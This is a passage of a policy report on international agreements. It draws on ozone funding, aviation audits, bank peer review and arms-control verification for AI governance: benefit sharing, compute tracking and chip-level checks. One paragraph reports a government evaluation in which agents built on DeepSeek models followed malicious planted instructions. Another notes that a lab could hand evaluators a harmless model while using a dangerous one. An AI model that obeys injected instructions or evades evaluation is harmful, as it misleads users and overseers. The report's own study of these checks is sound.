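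Suppose such a factory uses 50 tonnes of HFCs a year and switches to isobutane, which is flammable. It spends $560,000 on new equipment, including gas detectors and ventilation, but $100,000 of that is for extra production capacity. The Fund excludes that $100,000 but accepts up to $287,500 for more expensive components and other operating costs, which brings the eligible total to $747,500. The maximum for 50 tonnes is $688,000, so the company receives that amount and pays the remaining $159,500, which includes the extra capacity. Smaller firms can get more per kilogram.

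A company can't build a factory just to be paid for converting it, because capacity installed after 1 January 2020 does not qualify for payment. The cutoff is 1 January 2024 in India and other countries with later deadlines.

The government usually prepares its application with the World Bank or one of three UN agencies. The Fund's secretariat in Montreal checks the costs, and the Executive Committee then decides whether to approve the application. Most money now goes to national plans instead of single factories, and governments receive it in instalments as they report progress.

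Seven donor governments and seven recipients sit on the Committee. It works by consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. When all 14 members vote, a proposal therefore needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. At the World Bank, by contrast, the biggest shareholders have the most votes. In 2025 the United States sat on the Committee as a donor and China as a recipient.

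### How much, and how much to China

By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, the Committee had approved $4.49 billion and recipients had received $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The money has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries.

The Multilateral Fund reports that its three-year budget stayed between about $450 million and $575 million from 1994 to 2023, then jumped to $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 the parties cut it to $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier budgets, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports.

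The shortfall may turn out smaller than it looks, because the Fund has been slow to spend. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) reports that it approved $138 million of projects in 2025, while the new budget allows about $232 million a year. But spending is picking up. The Committee approved $111 million at one meeting in mid-2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

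Asia and the Pacific had received 61 per cent of all approved funds by mid-2025, and China is the largest recipient there. In July 2011 the Fund granted China $265 million to cut its use of the CFC substitutes called HCFCs, according to the Canadian research institute IISD (2011). In 2013 it offered up to $385 million more to close the factories that made them. The terms, described in ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013), required China to dismantle the production lines and barred plants that took the money from switching to HCFCs for feedstock, a use the treaty doesn't limit. Together the two agreements are worth up to $650 million, about a seventh of everything the Fund has approved.

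Hou (2025) reports in *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances* that China's environment ministry claims the country made half of all developing countries' reductions in these substances. If that is roughly right, China's large share of the money is unsurprising. That share also means that the United States and Japan have helped pay to convert Chinese industry for more than thirty years.

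### Later deadlines and fair terms

Article 5 parties also got more time:

| | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| HCFCs | Phase-out by 2020 | Phase-out by 2030 |
| HFCs | 85% cut by 2036 for most | 80% cut by 2045, or 85% by 2047 for India and some others |

The delay lets other countries pay to develop the substitutes and bring down their price. But it also rewards countries for increasing their use, because the limits are based on what each country used in a later base period. For CFCs, that was the average of 1995–97. A country that held its use at 10,000 tonnes a year in that period could use 64,500 tonnes in total between 2000 and 2009, while one that let its average rise to 20,000 could use 129,000. The Kigali Amendment has the same problem. India's base years are 2024 to 2026, so each extra tonne of an HFC that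 it uses in 2026 raises its starting allowance by a third of a tonne. Countries can still increase their use after the Fund's cut-off dates, but the Fund doesn't pay them for that growth.

Money and time were of limited use without the technology to make substitutes. Article 10A, added in London, requires every party to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes to developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Governments accepted this duty, but private companies owned most of the patents. Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade expert, said a Western producer wanted about $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, which Indian firms thought was worth $2 million to $8 million. One of those firms, SRF, eventually developed its own process. The parties set up a group to look for obstacles to such transfers, but the Multilateral Fund's *Report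 Of The Executive Committee* stated in 1998 that the group's members could not agree on a common position.

The duty worked better for companies that used the chemicals than for those that wanted to make the substitutes. A refrigerator maker could use the Fund's money to buy equipment on the open market, whereas an Indian chemical firm that wanted to make substitutes was asking DuPont and its peers to create a competitor.

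### What the money bought

Developing countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 2010, as the treaty required. China shut its last CFC plants for ordinary uses in July 2007, two and a half years early, under an agreement that paid it to do so. The Fund's completed projects have eliminated slightly more ozone-depleting chemicals than planned, at about $8,800 per tonne, with each tonne weighted by the damage it does to ozone. For HFCs, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that use in developing countries began falling in 2023.

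It is hard to tell how much of this the money caused. The Fund says it has helped to avoid greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and estimates that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2021. Multiplying the two gives about $3.6 billion, most of what the Fund had approved by then. The Fund therefore appears to attribute every tonne to its own spending, including reductions that cheaper substitutes or the trade ban would have caused anyway.

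Some companies would have changed without help. Once American and European customers stopped buying goods that contained CFCs, exporters had to convert whether or not the Fund paid. The Fund has also paid some factories twice. Many factories used its money to replace CFCs with HFCs and can now get more to replace the HFCs, on the same terms as factories converting for the first time. Critics can fairly call this a reward for a poor choice, although the treaty didn't restrict HFCs at the time and few alternatives were ready.

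Delay is the easiest failing to document. In 2016 the parties asked for rules on HFC funding within two years, but the Committee did not agree on the main ones until December 2024. By May 2025 it had approved projects to eliminate 12,180 tonnes of HFC use, but only 895 tonnes had been eliminated. Donors and recipients each have a veto, so either side can hold out over money. The equal vote that brought China and India in is probably partly why progress is slow.

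Even so, the Fund was good value for the donors. By the American government's estimates, described earlier, the treaty was worth trillions of dollars to the United States alone. Donors could have wasted half of the $5 billion and still gained far more than they spent, as long as the rest helped keep China and India from building a large CFC industry.

### Smaller payments in aviation

Aviation has nothing comparable. ICAO's safety fund depends on donations and has usually had only a few million dollars to spend. ICAO also sends experts to train inspectors and modernise airports, but the states that receive this help mostly pay for it with their own money or with loans.

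States need less persuading here, because a country with bad inspectors endangers its own passengers first and may lose its routes to Europe. Countries have also used payments in aviation where the benefit goes mainly to others. Iceland and Greenland lie under the busy routes across the North Atlantic, and few of the aircraft that rely on their controllers and weather stations land there. Under agreements first made in the 1940s and 1950s, other countries and their airlines cover 95 per cent of the agreed costs. Iceland and Denmark pay the rest because they also benefit.

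### Sharing AI with countries that don't lead it

Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory and no reason to expect one soon. They would join an AI agreement as users of the technology, and their cooperation would matter mainly because they can host data centres, report incidents and refuse unsafe systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leading countries could offer them: resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the profits.

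The UN has so far concentrated on the first of these and on skills. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries through voluntary contributions. He proposed a Global Fund for AI, and in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. That would be more than half of what donors have pledged to protect the ozone layer over 35 years.

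China has its own programme of AI support for developing countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that more than 140 countries co-sponsored. That September, China published an action plan that promised developing countries ten training courses by the end of 2025. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, he offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so a government can run one without paying a licence fee, provided it has the chips. The United States mostly offers sales, and under an executive order of July 2025 it promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

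These offers come with few obligations, which is their main difference from the ozone fund. Countries that took the Multilateral Fund's money had already accepted a schedule of cuts, whereas a country can send officials on a course in Shanghai without agreeing to test models or report accidents. Cullen O'Keefe suggested a firmer bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024), in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits more widely and use export controls to stop others from undermining the rules.

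Evaluation skills would be the easiest place to start, because a fund could estimate their cost much as the ozone fund does for a factory. Suppose a national testing team needs 15 specialists at $150,000 each and $2 million of computing every year, for a total of $4.25 million. Fifty such teams would cost about $640 million over three years, slightly less than the ozone fund's new budget. In return, the recipients could promise to test systems before their governments use them and to share the results.

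Computing power is riskier to give away. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology. India, which never signed it, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A data centre is much easier to repurpose than a reactor. Renting out computing time that the supplier can cut off would be safer than shipping chips, though poorer countries may not want to depend on such a supplier.

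### Paying a rival to hold back

Donors could agree on the cost of converting a refrigerator factory because they could look up the price of the equipment. It would be harder to agree on how much to pay China or the United States to slow AI development, because nobody knows what it is worth to build the most capable AI system first, and the state being paid would have an incentive to exaggerate.

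Paying far more than it costs to prevent a harm can encourage more of it, as happened in a carbon-trading scheme under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the credits were worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants produced more of the gas while they could claim credits for it. A government that earned money by cancelling dangerous training runs would likewise have a reason to plan more of them.

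The sums would also be far larger. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, nearly a hundred times what donors have pledged to the Multilateral Fund. If Washington gave Beijing $10 billion to delay an AI model, the gap between them would shift by $20 billion in China's favour, and China could spend the money on chips or missiles. Few politicians in either country would vote to pay the other on those terms. The United States could tolerate paying for Chinese refrigerators because they posed no military threat.

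States have occasionally paid rivals for restraint. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, to be diluted and used as reactor fuel. The deal ran until 2013 and both sides kept to it. But Russia was desperate for money in 1993 and had far more uranium than it needed, whereas the two leading AI powers are not short of money and do not regard their best models as surplus.

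The two countries have other things to trade. They could exchange methods for keeping a model under control, which would make both safer as long as the methods didn't also make the models more capable. They could accept each other's test results, so companies wouldn't have to repeat every test abroad. China would value relief from export controls more, and the United States would value secure supplies of rare earths more, but each government values its controls as a weapon against the other.

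Restraint is the most valuable thing either state can offer the other. If both hold back by a similar amount, neither has to put a price on its lead or send money to a rival, and the gap between them need not change. A state that is well ahead would still want something extra, as in the earlier example of a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each would also need to verify that the other was holding back, which is much harder than checking whether a factory has replaced its equipment.

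## Checking whether states keep their promises

A state that holds back because its rival has promised to do the same needs a way to check whether the rival is keeping its word. In aviation, ICAO's auditors examine national regulators. In banking, supervisors from several countries review another country's rules. For ozone, scientists measure the controlled gases in the air and compare the results with what governments report.

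### Auditing the regulator

ICAO began auditing its members in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine the government body that licenses pilots and certifies airlines, not the airlines. ICAO could never inspect every airline in the world, but a competent national regulator can inspect its own country's airlines all year round.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. A state needs an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance for them. It must also license and certify people and companies, keep inspecting them, and make sure they fix any problems.

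The auditors divide these elements into protocol questions and ask for evidence on each. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. A state's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply. For example, if 90 questions don't apply to a state because it builds no aircraft, and it satisfies the auditors on 490 of the other 700, it scores 70 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a state can raise its score by dealing with the easy ones first. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

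The world average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. The regional averages at the end of 2024 show where states do well and badly:

| Region | Aviation law | Continuing inspection | Fixing safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |
| South America | 78.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
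| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| World | 78.3% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

In every region, states score higher on having a law than on fixing the problems they find. A government can adapt another country's law once, but it has to pay its inspectors every year and support them when they challenge an airline.

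The scores can also be badly out of date. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need almost 13 years to visit all 193 members. By the end of 2024 it had never audited six of them, including Somalia and Yemen. States can ask for a postponement, and ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports seven postponements in 2025 against 20 completed activities. A regulator can change considerably between visits. In repeat audits over the past decade, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. Serkan Simitcioglu, the ICAO official in charge of the programme, sees a clear need to consider a time limit on old results, but ICAO has not decided on one.

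Auditors may also mistake good paperwork for good supervision. Before new questions on safety management took effect in August 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to check whether people use a procedure, not just whether it exists.

### Publishing the worst findings

Auditors can declare a significant safety concern, for example when a regulator lets an airline that doesn't meet the minimum standards keep flying. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) describes such a concern as an urgent deficiency that poses an immediate risk to safety, and records one new case that year. The finding is about the regulator, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the public page of scores, warns that it doesn't necessarily mean a particular airline is unsafe.

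At first ICAO kept its audit reports confidential. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should let ICAO publish their results by March 2008, and that ICAO would name any state that refused. Since 2014 ICAO has also published significant safety concerns that states fail to resolve quickly.

Thailand shows how publicity can push a state to keep its promises. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. ICAO told other governments, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In June ICAO put a red flag next to Thailand's name on its website. That October Thailand replaced the regulator with a new authority, which began re-examining the country's international airlines from scratch. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The effect of publication is hard to separate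 from that of the flight restrictions, but Japan and South Korea imposed those restrictions because ICAO had shared its finding.

Researchers have found that countries that comply better with ICAO standards have lower fatality rates. Spence (2013) reported that this held whatever a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, but fatality rates also varied with GDP and population. An earlier ICAO report, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarised, found a correlation between audit scores and accident rates.

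These studies don't show that raising a score prevents crashes, because a government that can run a good regulator probably also has better airports and airlines with newer aircraft. ICAO's evidence is weaker. It compares actual fatal accidents since 1999 with the number there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975–99. Any improvement in aviation safety would widen that gap, whether or not audits caused it, and ICAO also credits better technology.

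### Bank supervisors as reviewers

Since 2012, members of the Basel Committee, which has no inspectors of its own, have reviewed one another's rules. A team of specialists from other countries compares the national rules with the Basel text, section by section, and visits the authorities to discuss any differences. The team uses data from banks to estimate how much each difference changes their capital ratios. It then proposes a grade for each section and for the rules as a whole: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

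By the end of 2016 the Committee had reviewed the capital rules of all its members. China received the top overall grade in September 2013, after its regulators corrected several discrepancies during the review. The Committee graded the United States largely compliant. In December 2014 it graded the European Union's rules materially non-compliant.

The EU's worst mark was for derivatives. When a bank's customer becomes less likely to pay, its derivative contracts are worth less to the bank, and Basel III requires banks to hold capital against that risk. The EU had exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. Nine of the Committee's members were EU countries, so a panel of peers was unlikely to have invented the problem to embarrass the EU, but the EU kept the exemption anyway.

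These reviews are much better at revealing missing rules than at revealing supervisors who fail to enforce them. The Committee graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant in 2013, ten years before Credit Suisse collapsed. In a December 2023 report on the collapse, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, said it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated high or critical. FINMA had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not got the bank to fix them, and it asked for stronger powers. Comparing the Swiss rulebook with the Basel text couldn't have revealed any of this.

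The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine bank supervision itself, but their reviews rely on interviews and documents and can be years apart. The Basel Committee's 2013 comparisons of banks' risk weights came closer to measuring results because they tested the figures banks produced.

### Measuring the air

Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, every party reports each year how much of each controlled chemical it has made, imported and exported. The Ozone Secretariat can compare one country's exports with another's imports, but it has no inspectors to send to factories. If a plant secretly makes CFCs and sells them within the country, the trade records will not show it.

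CFCs end up in the atmosphere, where two networks of measuring stations have tracked them since the 1970s. NOAA runs one and an international group of universities and agencies runs the other, though neither was set up to check compliance with a treaty.

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. The gas still leaked from old insulating foam and refrigerators, so scientists expected emissions to fall gradually. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012.

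Scientists can work out CFC-11 emissions from the change in the total amount in the atmosphere, because sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys a roughly constant share of the gas each year. In round numbers, the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. If it falls by only 32,000 tonnes, emissions were 68,000 tonnes.

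Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 upwards can also slow its decline, so Montzka's team ran several models to allow for them. They concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, so the new source was probably in the north. Other pollutants that reached a station in Hawaii along with the CFC-11 suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

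Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location a year later in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind carries polluted air to a station, the concentration rises above its normal level for a few hours or days. Researchers can use weather models to trace where that air has been and, with several years of these spikes, calculate which map of emissions best fits the readings.

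The spikes at Jeju had grown since 2012, particularly in air from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000. That accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Four modelling methods gave similar answers, so an error in any one of them was less of a concern.

The air measurements couldn't identify individual factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

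China sent inspectors to foam manufacturers, closed illegal plants and promised its own network to monitor these gases. It also said its inspectors had found much less illegal CFC-11 than the scientists' estimates implied. Montzka and colleagues (2021) found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. China never fully accepted the scientists' figures, but measurements from the same stations that had detected the problem showed that it had largely gone.

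The case also exposed gaps in the network. The increase began around 2012, and nobody reported it until 2018. Researchers traced about half of it to eastern China because two stations happened to be downwind. They had too few stations near India, Russia, Africa and South America to say where much of the rest came from. If the illegal factories had been in one of those places, scientists would have known that someone was cheating but probably could not have identified who it was.

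### Inspections in arms control

States fear giving away secrets in arms control, as they do with AI, which makes it a closer parallel than ozone in this respect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, and concludes that any serious AI agreement will probably need effective verification.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme while it was a party, and the world learned of it from defectors. The United States later rejected a verification plan, partly because inspectors might learn its companies' secrets. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a short-notice inspection that the suspected state can't refuse. No party had requested one by 2025, perhaps because a state that accuses another and finds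 nothing looks foolish.

Washington and Moscow accepted much closer inspection of their nuclear weapons. Under the START I treaty, inspectors from each country monitored certain factories in the other around the clock. They could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026. Inspections that depend on a rival's consent can therefore end when relations are worst, whereas Japan and South Korea could keep measuring Chinese air without Beijing's consent.

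### Power use and satellite images

AI training uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, though it releases no telltale gas. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months if they ran at the same speed as in the earlier example. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

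Satellites can photograph the cooling units and power lines that large AI data centres need. In November 2025 Epoch AI published estimates for 13 such sites in the United States, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimated some sites' power use partly by counting rooftop fans. Together, the 13 sites held about 15 per cent of the computing power that AI chip makers had delivered worldwide.

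This is the closest equivalent in AI to an air sample. It requires no one's consent and gives a rival little information that it can't already get from its own satellites. It can be used now, though Epoch's method would work less well in China, where outsiders have fewer permits and company statements to consult.

But images show only how large a data centre is. A site that trains a new model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions. A training run at the EU's threshold would need only about 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply without attracting attention. Developers can also spread the work over several sites. In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect announced that it had trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. That run was less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so it doesn't prove that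 anyone could hide a frontier model this way.

### Keeping track of chips

A register of advanced chips would show where the computing power is, including in buildings that look ordinary from above. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could record each chip at the factory and require owners to report when they sell or move it.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a state has registered 200,000 chips at declared sites and secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random from the register and ask to see them, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. In general, if a share *s* of the chips is missing, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

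The calculation works only for chips on the register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand American-designed chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, and a register that left them out would be of little use to Washington.

A complete register would show each side how much computing power the other has and where it is. Military planners would value that information, so a state that feared an attack on its data centres would hesitate to hand it over.

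Parts of a register already exist. American export licences record many foreign sales, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. Beijing might object to a compulsory version. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or switch them off. Nvidia denied that they did.

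### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors on site could count chips, examine how they are connected, compare the building with its declared layout and interview engineers. A visit would help resolve a suspicion raised by a satellite image, much as the campaigners followed up on the air measurements by questioning foam companies.

Inspectors would also see more than they need to. The wiring of a cluster can reveal how a developer trains its models, and a hostile inspector with access to the machines might try to steal the model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, found that countries need more trust to share complex safety technology, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. States could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which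 rooms inspectors may enter and what equipment they may carry, as they have for weapons plants.

Counting chips requires no new technology, so two governments could start basic inspections as soon as they agreed to them. They have made no such agreement, and neither has trained inspectors for the job.

Informants might be more useful than inspectors. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, before international inspectors visited them. A secret AI training run would need engineers, some of whom might object to it. But an employee in China or the United States who reported one to the other country would risk prosecution as a spy. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing to protect people who report to an international body instead.

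### Checks built into chips

An inspector can't tell what chips are computing by counting them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would periodically record a fingerprint of the model it was training, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. The developer would keep a full record of the training. An inspector could then pick a fingerprint, ask for the matching part of the record and repeat that part of the training. If the result didn't match the fingerprint, the developer had trained something else.

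An inspector could do all this without taking the model away, because the repeat run could happen on a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The system would show how much computing went into a model and could show what data the developer used. In principle, it would reveal almost nothing else to a rival.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether states follow rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with these methods, but that some of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

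Many servers can issue a certificate showing what software they are running. In October 2025, American researchers showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could steal the keys behind these certificates and forge them. The attacker could also undermine the certificates for Nvidia's AI chips. A cloud customer may accept that risk, because the company that runs the data centre has little reason to attack its own machines. Under a treaty, however, the state that owns the servers might want to cheat.

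Separate monitoring devices could avoid some of this, because the two sides could design them together and seal them against tampering. But China and the United States would each still suspect a device that came from the other. This method is the least ready, because the devices must be designed, built and tested against attack before anyone relies on them, though it could be used to check things that the other methods can't.

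### Tests by outsiders

Outside evaluators can test a finished model for dangerous abilities. Governments and companies already do this, and by late 2026 some frontier laboratories had begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. Such tests reveal how capable a model is, which is information a rival would want, but evaluators can keep detailed results confidential and report only whether the model passed.

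Governments can also test a rival's models without asking if the weights are available to download. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own computers. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American models in the comparison to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre's job includes promoting American AI, so China has reason to distrust the result, but anyone else can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

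That works only for published models. China can't download the best American models, and neither country can sample a model that a company keeps for its own use. A laboratory could submit a harmless version for testing and use a more dangerous one internally. Evaluators would need something like Shavit's fingerprints to know they had the right model.

### Large training runs and small ones

Many critics of nuclear-style agreements on AI argue that software is too easy to copy and hide. Hatz reports this objection and others, such as the large role of private companies and disagreement about the risks. Supporters of verification reply that chips matter more than software. Several studies in the review treat advanced chips as AI's counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium, because the chips are scarce, physical and hard to make.

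For the largest training runs, the supporters have the better case. A developer that needed 100,000 chips for several months would have to hide the purchases, the building, the electricity use and a large staff, so a rival would have several chances to notice. Two willing governments could begin checking with declared sites, satellite images and random chip counts, without waiting for new hardware.

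The critics have the better case once a capable model exists. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had turned V3 into R1 with 512 chips and less than two weeks of main training, at a cost of about $294,000. A cluster of that size would draw less than one megawatt, and no satellite would pick it out. V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, so a thief or a customer could carry them out on one portable drive. A treaty banning dangerous modifications of published models would be nearly unenforceable.

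How quickly cheating is detected also matters. The ozone layer could withstand six years of undetected cheating because the gas does its damage over decades and China stopped most of the emissions soon after the scientists reported them. A developer can finish a frontier model in a few months and copy it the same day. An AI agreement would therefore need checks during training, because inspectors who proved a year later that a training run had broken the rules would be too late to prevent it.

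## What follows when a state breaks the rules

Air samples or satellite images can show that a state has broken an agreement, but no court has police who can force Washington, Beijing or Moscow to comply. Other governments must choose whether to help the offender comply, shame it, punish it or leave the agreement. Scholars disagree about which of these works because they disagree about why states break agreements.

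### Help or punishment

*On Compliance* (1993), by the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments keep most of their agreements most of the time and that few breaches are calculated. Breaches more often happen because the rule is vague, the government lacks the money, skill or control over its own companies to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the negotiators allowed. Penalties do little about these problems, so the paper recommends reporting, discussion and technical help. Political scientists call this the management theory of compliance.

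George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that governments sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were more interested in a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise do. Their enforcement theory holds that a deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a bigger penalty.

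Suppose a state loses 1 from its first unit of restraint, 2 from its second, 3 from its third and so on, because it gives up the easiest things first. It then loses 3 by keeping a treaty that asks for two units, and 55 by keeping one that asks for ten. The second treaty asks for five times as much restraint, but a state avoids about 18 times as much loss by breaking it.

The theories differ on who will break the rules. The management theory implies that offenders will mostly be poor or disorganised states, and will comply once they get help. The enforcement theory implies that rich, capable states will also break rules that become burdensome, and will continue until they face consequences.

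### Russia misses the CFC deadline

Governments regularly use the ozone treaty's procedure for handling breaches. Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the United States proposed an elaborate version late in the 1987 talks. Some Europeans thought the proposal was a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the negotiators left the details for later. The parties adopted the final procedure in 1992.

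An Implementation Committee of ten parties handles each case. Another party or the secretariat can raise a concern, or a state can report itself. The committee questions the state, tries to agree on a solution with it and sends a recommendation to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do. The parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

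At first the committee mostly chased missing data. By the end of 1995 it had summoned 16 parties that persistently failed to report. Four ignored the summons, but half of those it questioned brought their figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. Mauritania, the only country whose funding was threatened, responded almost immediately.

Russia was a much harder case. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning that they might miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for giving up CFCs. According to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), the committee treated this warning as a formal self-report, although Russia had not called it one.

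Russia had met the earlier limits only because its industry shrank when the Soviet economy collapsed. It asked for up to five more years, money to convert its factories and no limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from an obligation. The first argument was weak because Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment in January 1992.

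The committee replied that nothing in the treaty allowed it to extend one country's deadline. The parties responded in December 1995 with the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, which required Russia to explain how it would fund, carry out and enforce the phase-out, and to report on its progress every year. Russia could export the chemicals to former Soviet neighbours such as Belarus and Ukraine if it made sure they did not resell them. The parties recommended foreign aid, but Russia would receive the money only if it settled any questions with the committee.

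Russia objected to the export limits and demanded a vote. The secretariat ruled that one objection did not prevent a consensus, and the decision stood. Werksman suggests that this ruling may have mattered more than the decision itself, because it meant that a state in breach could not veto the response. The wording on exports was weaker, since it allowed Russia to sell to its neighbours without expressly banning other sales, though Russia later restricted sales to developing countries too.

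Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, provided the aid in three instalments. Before releasing the second, the Facility required confirmation from the Ozone Secretariat that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily.

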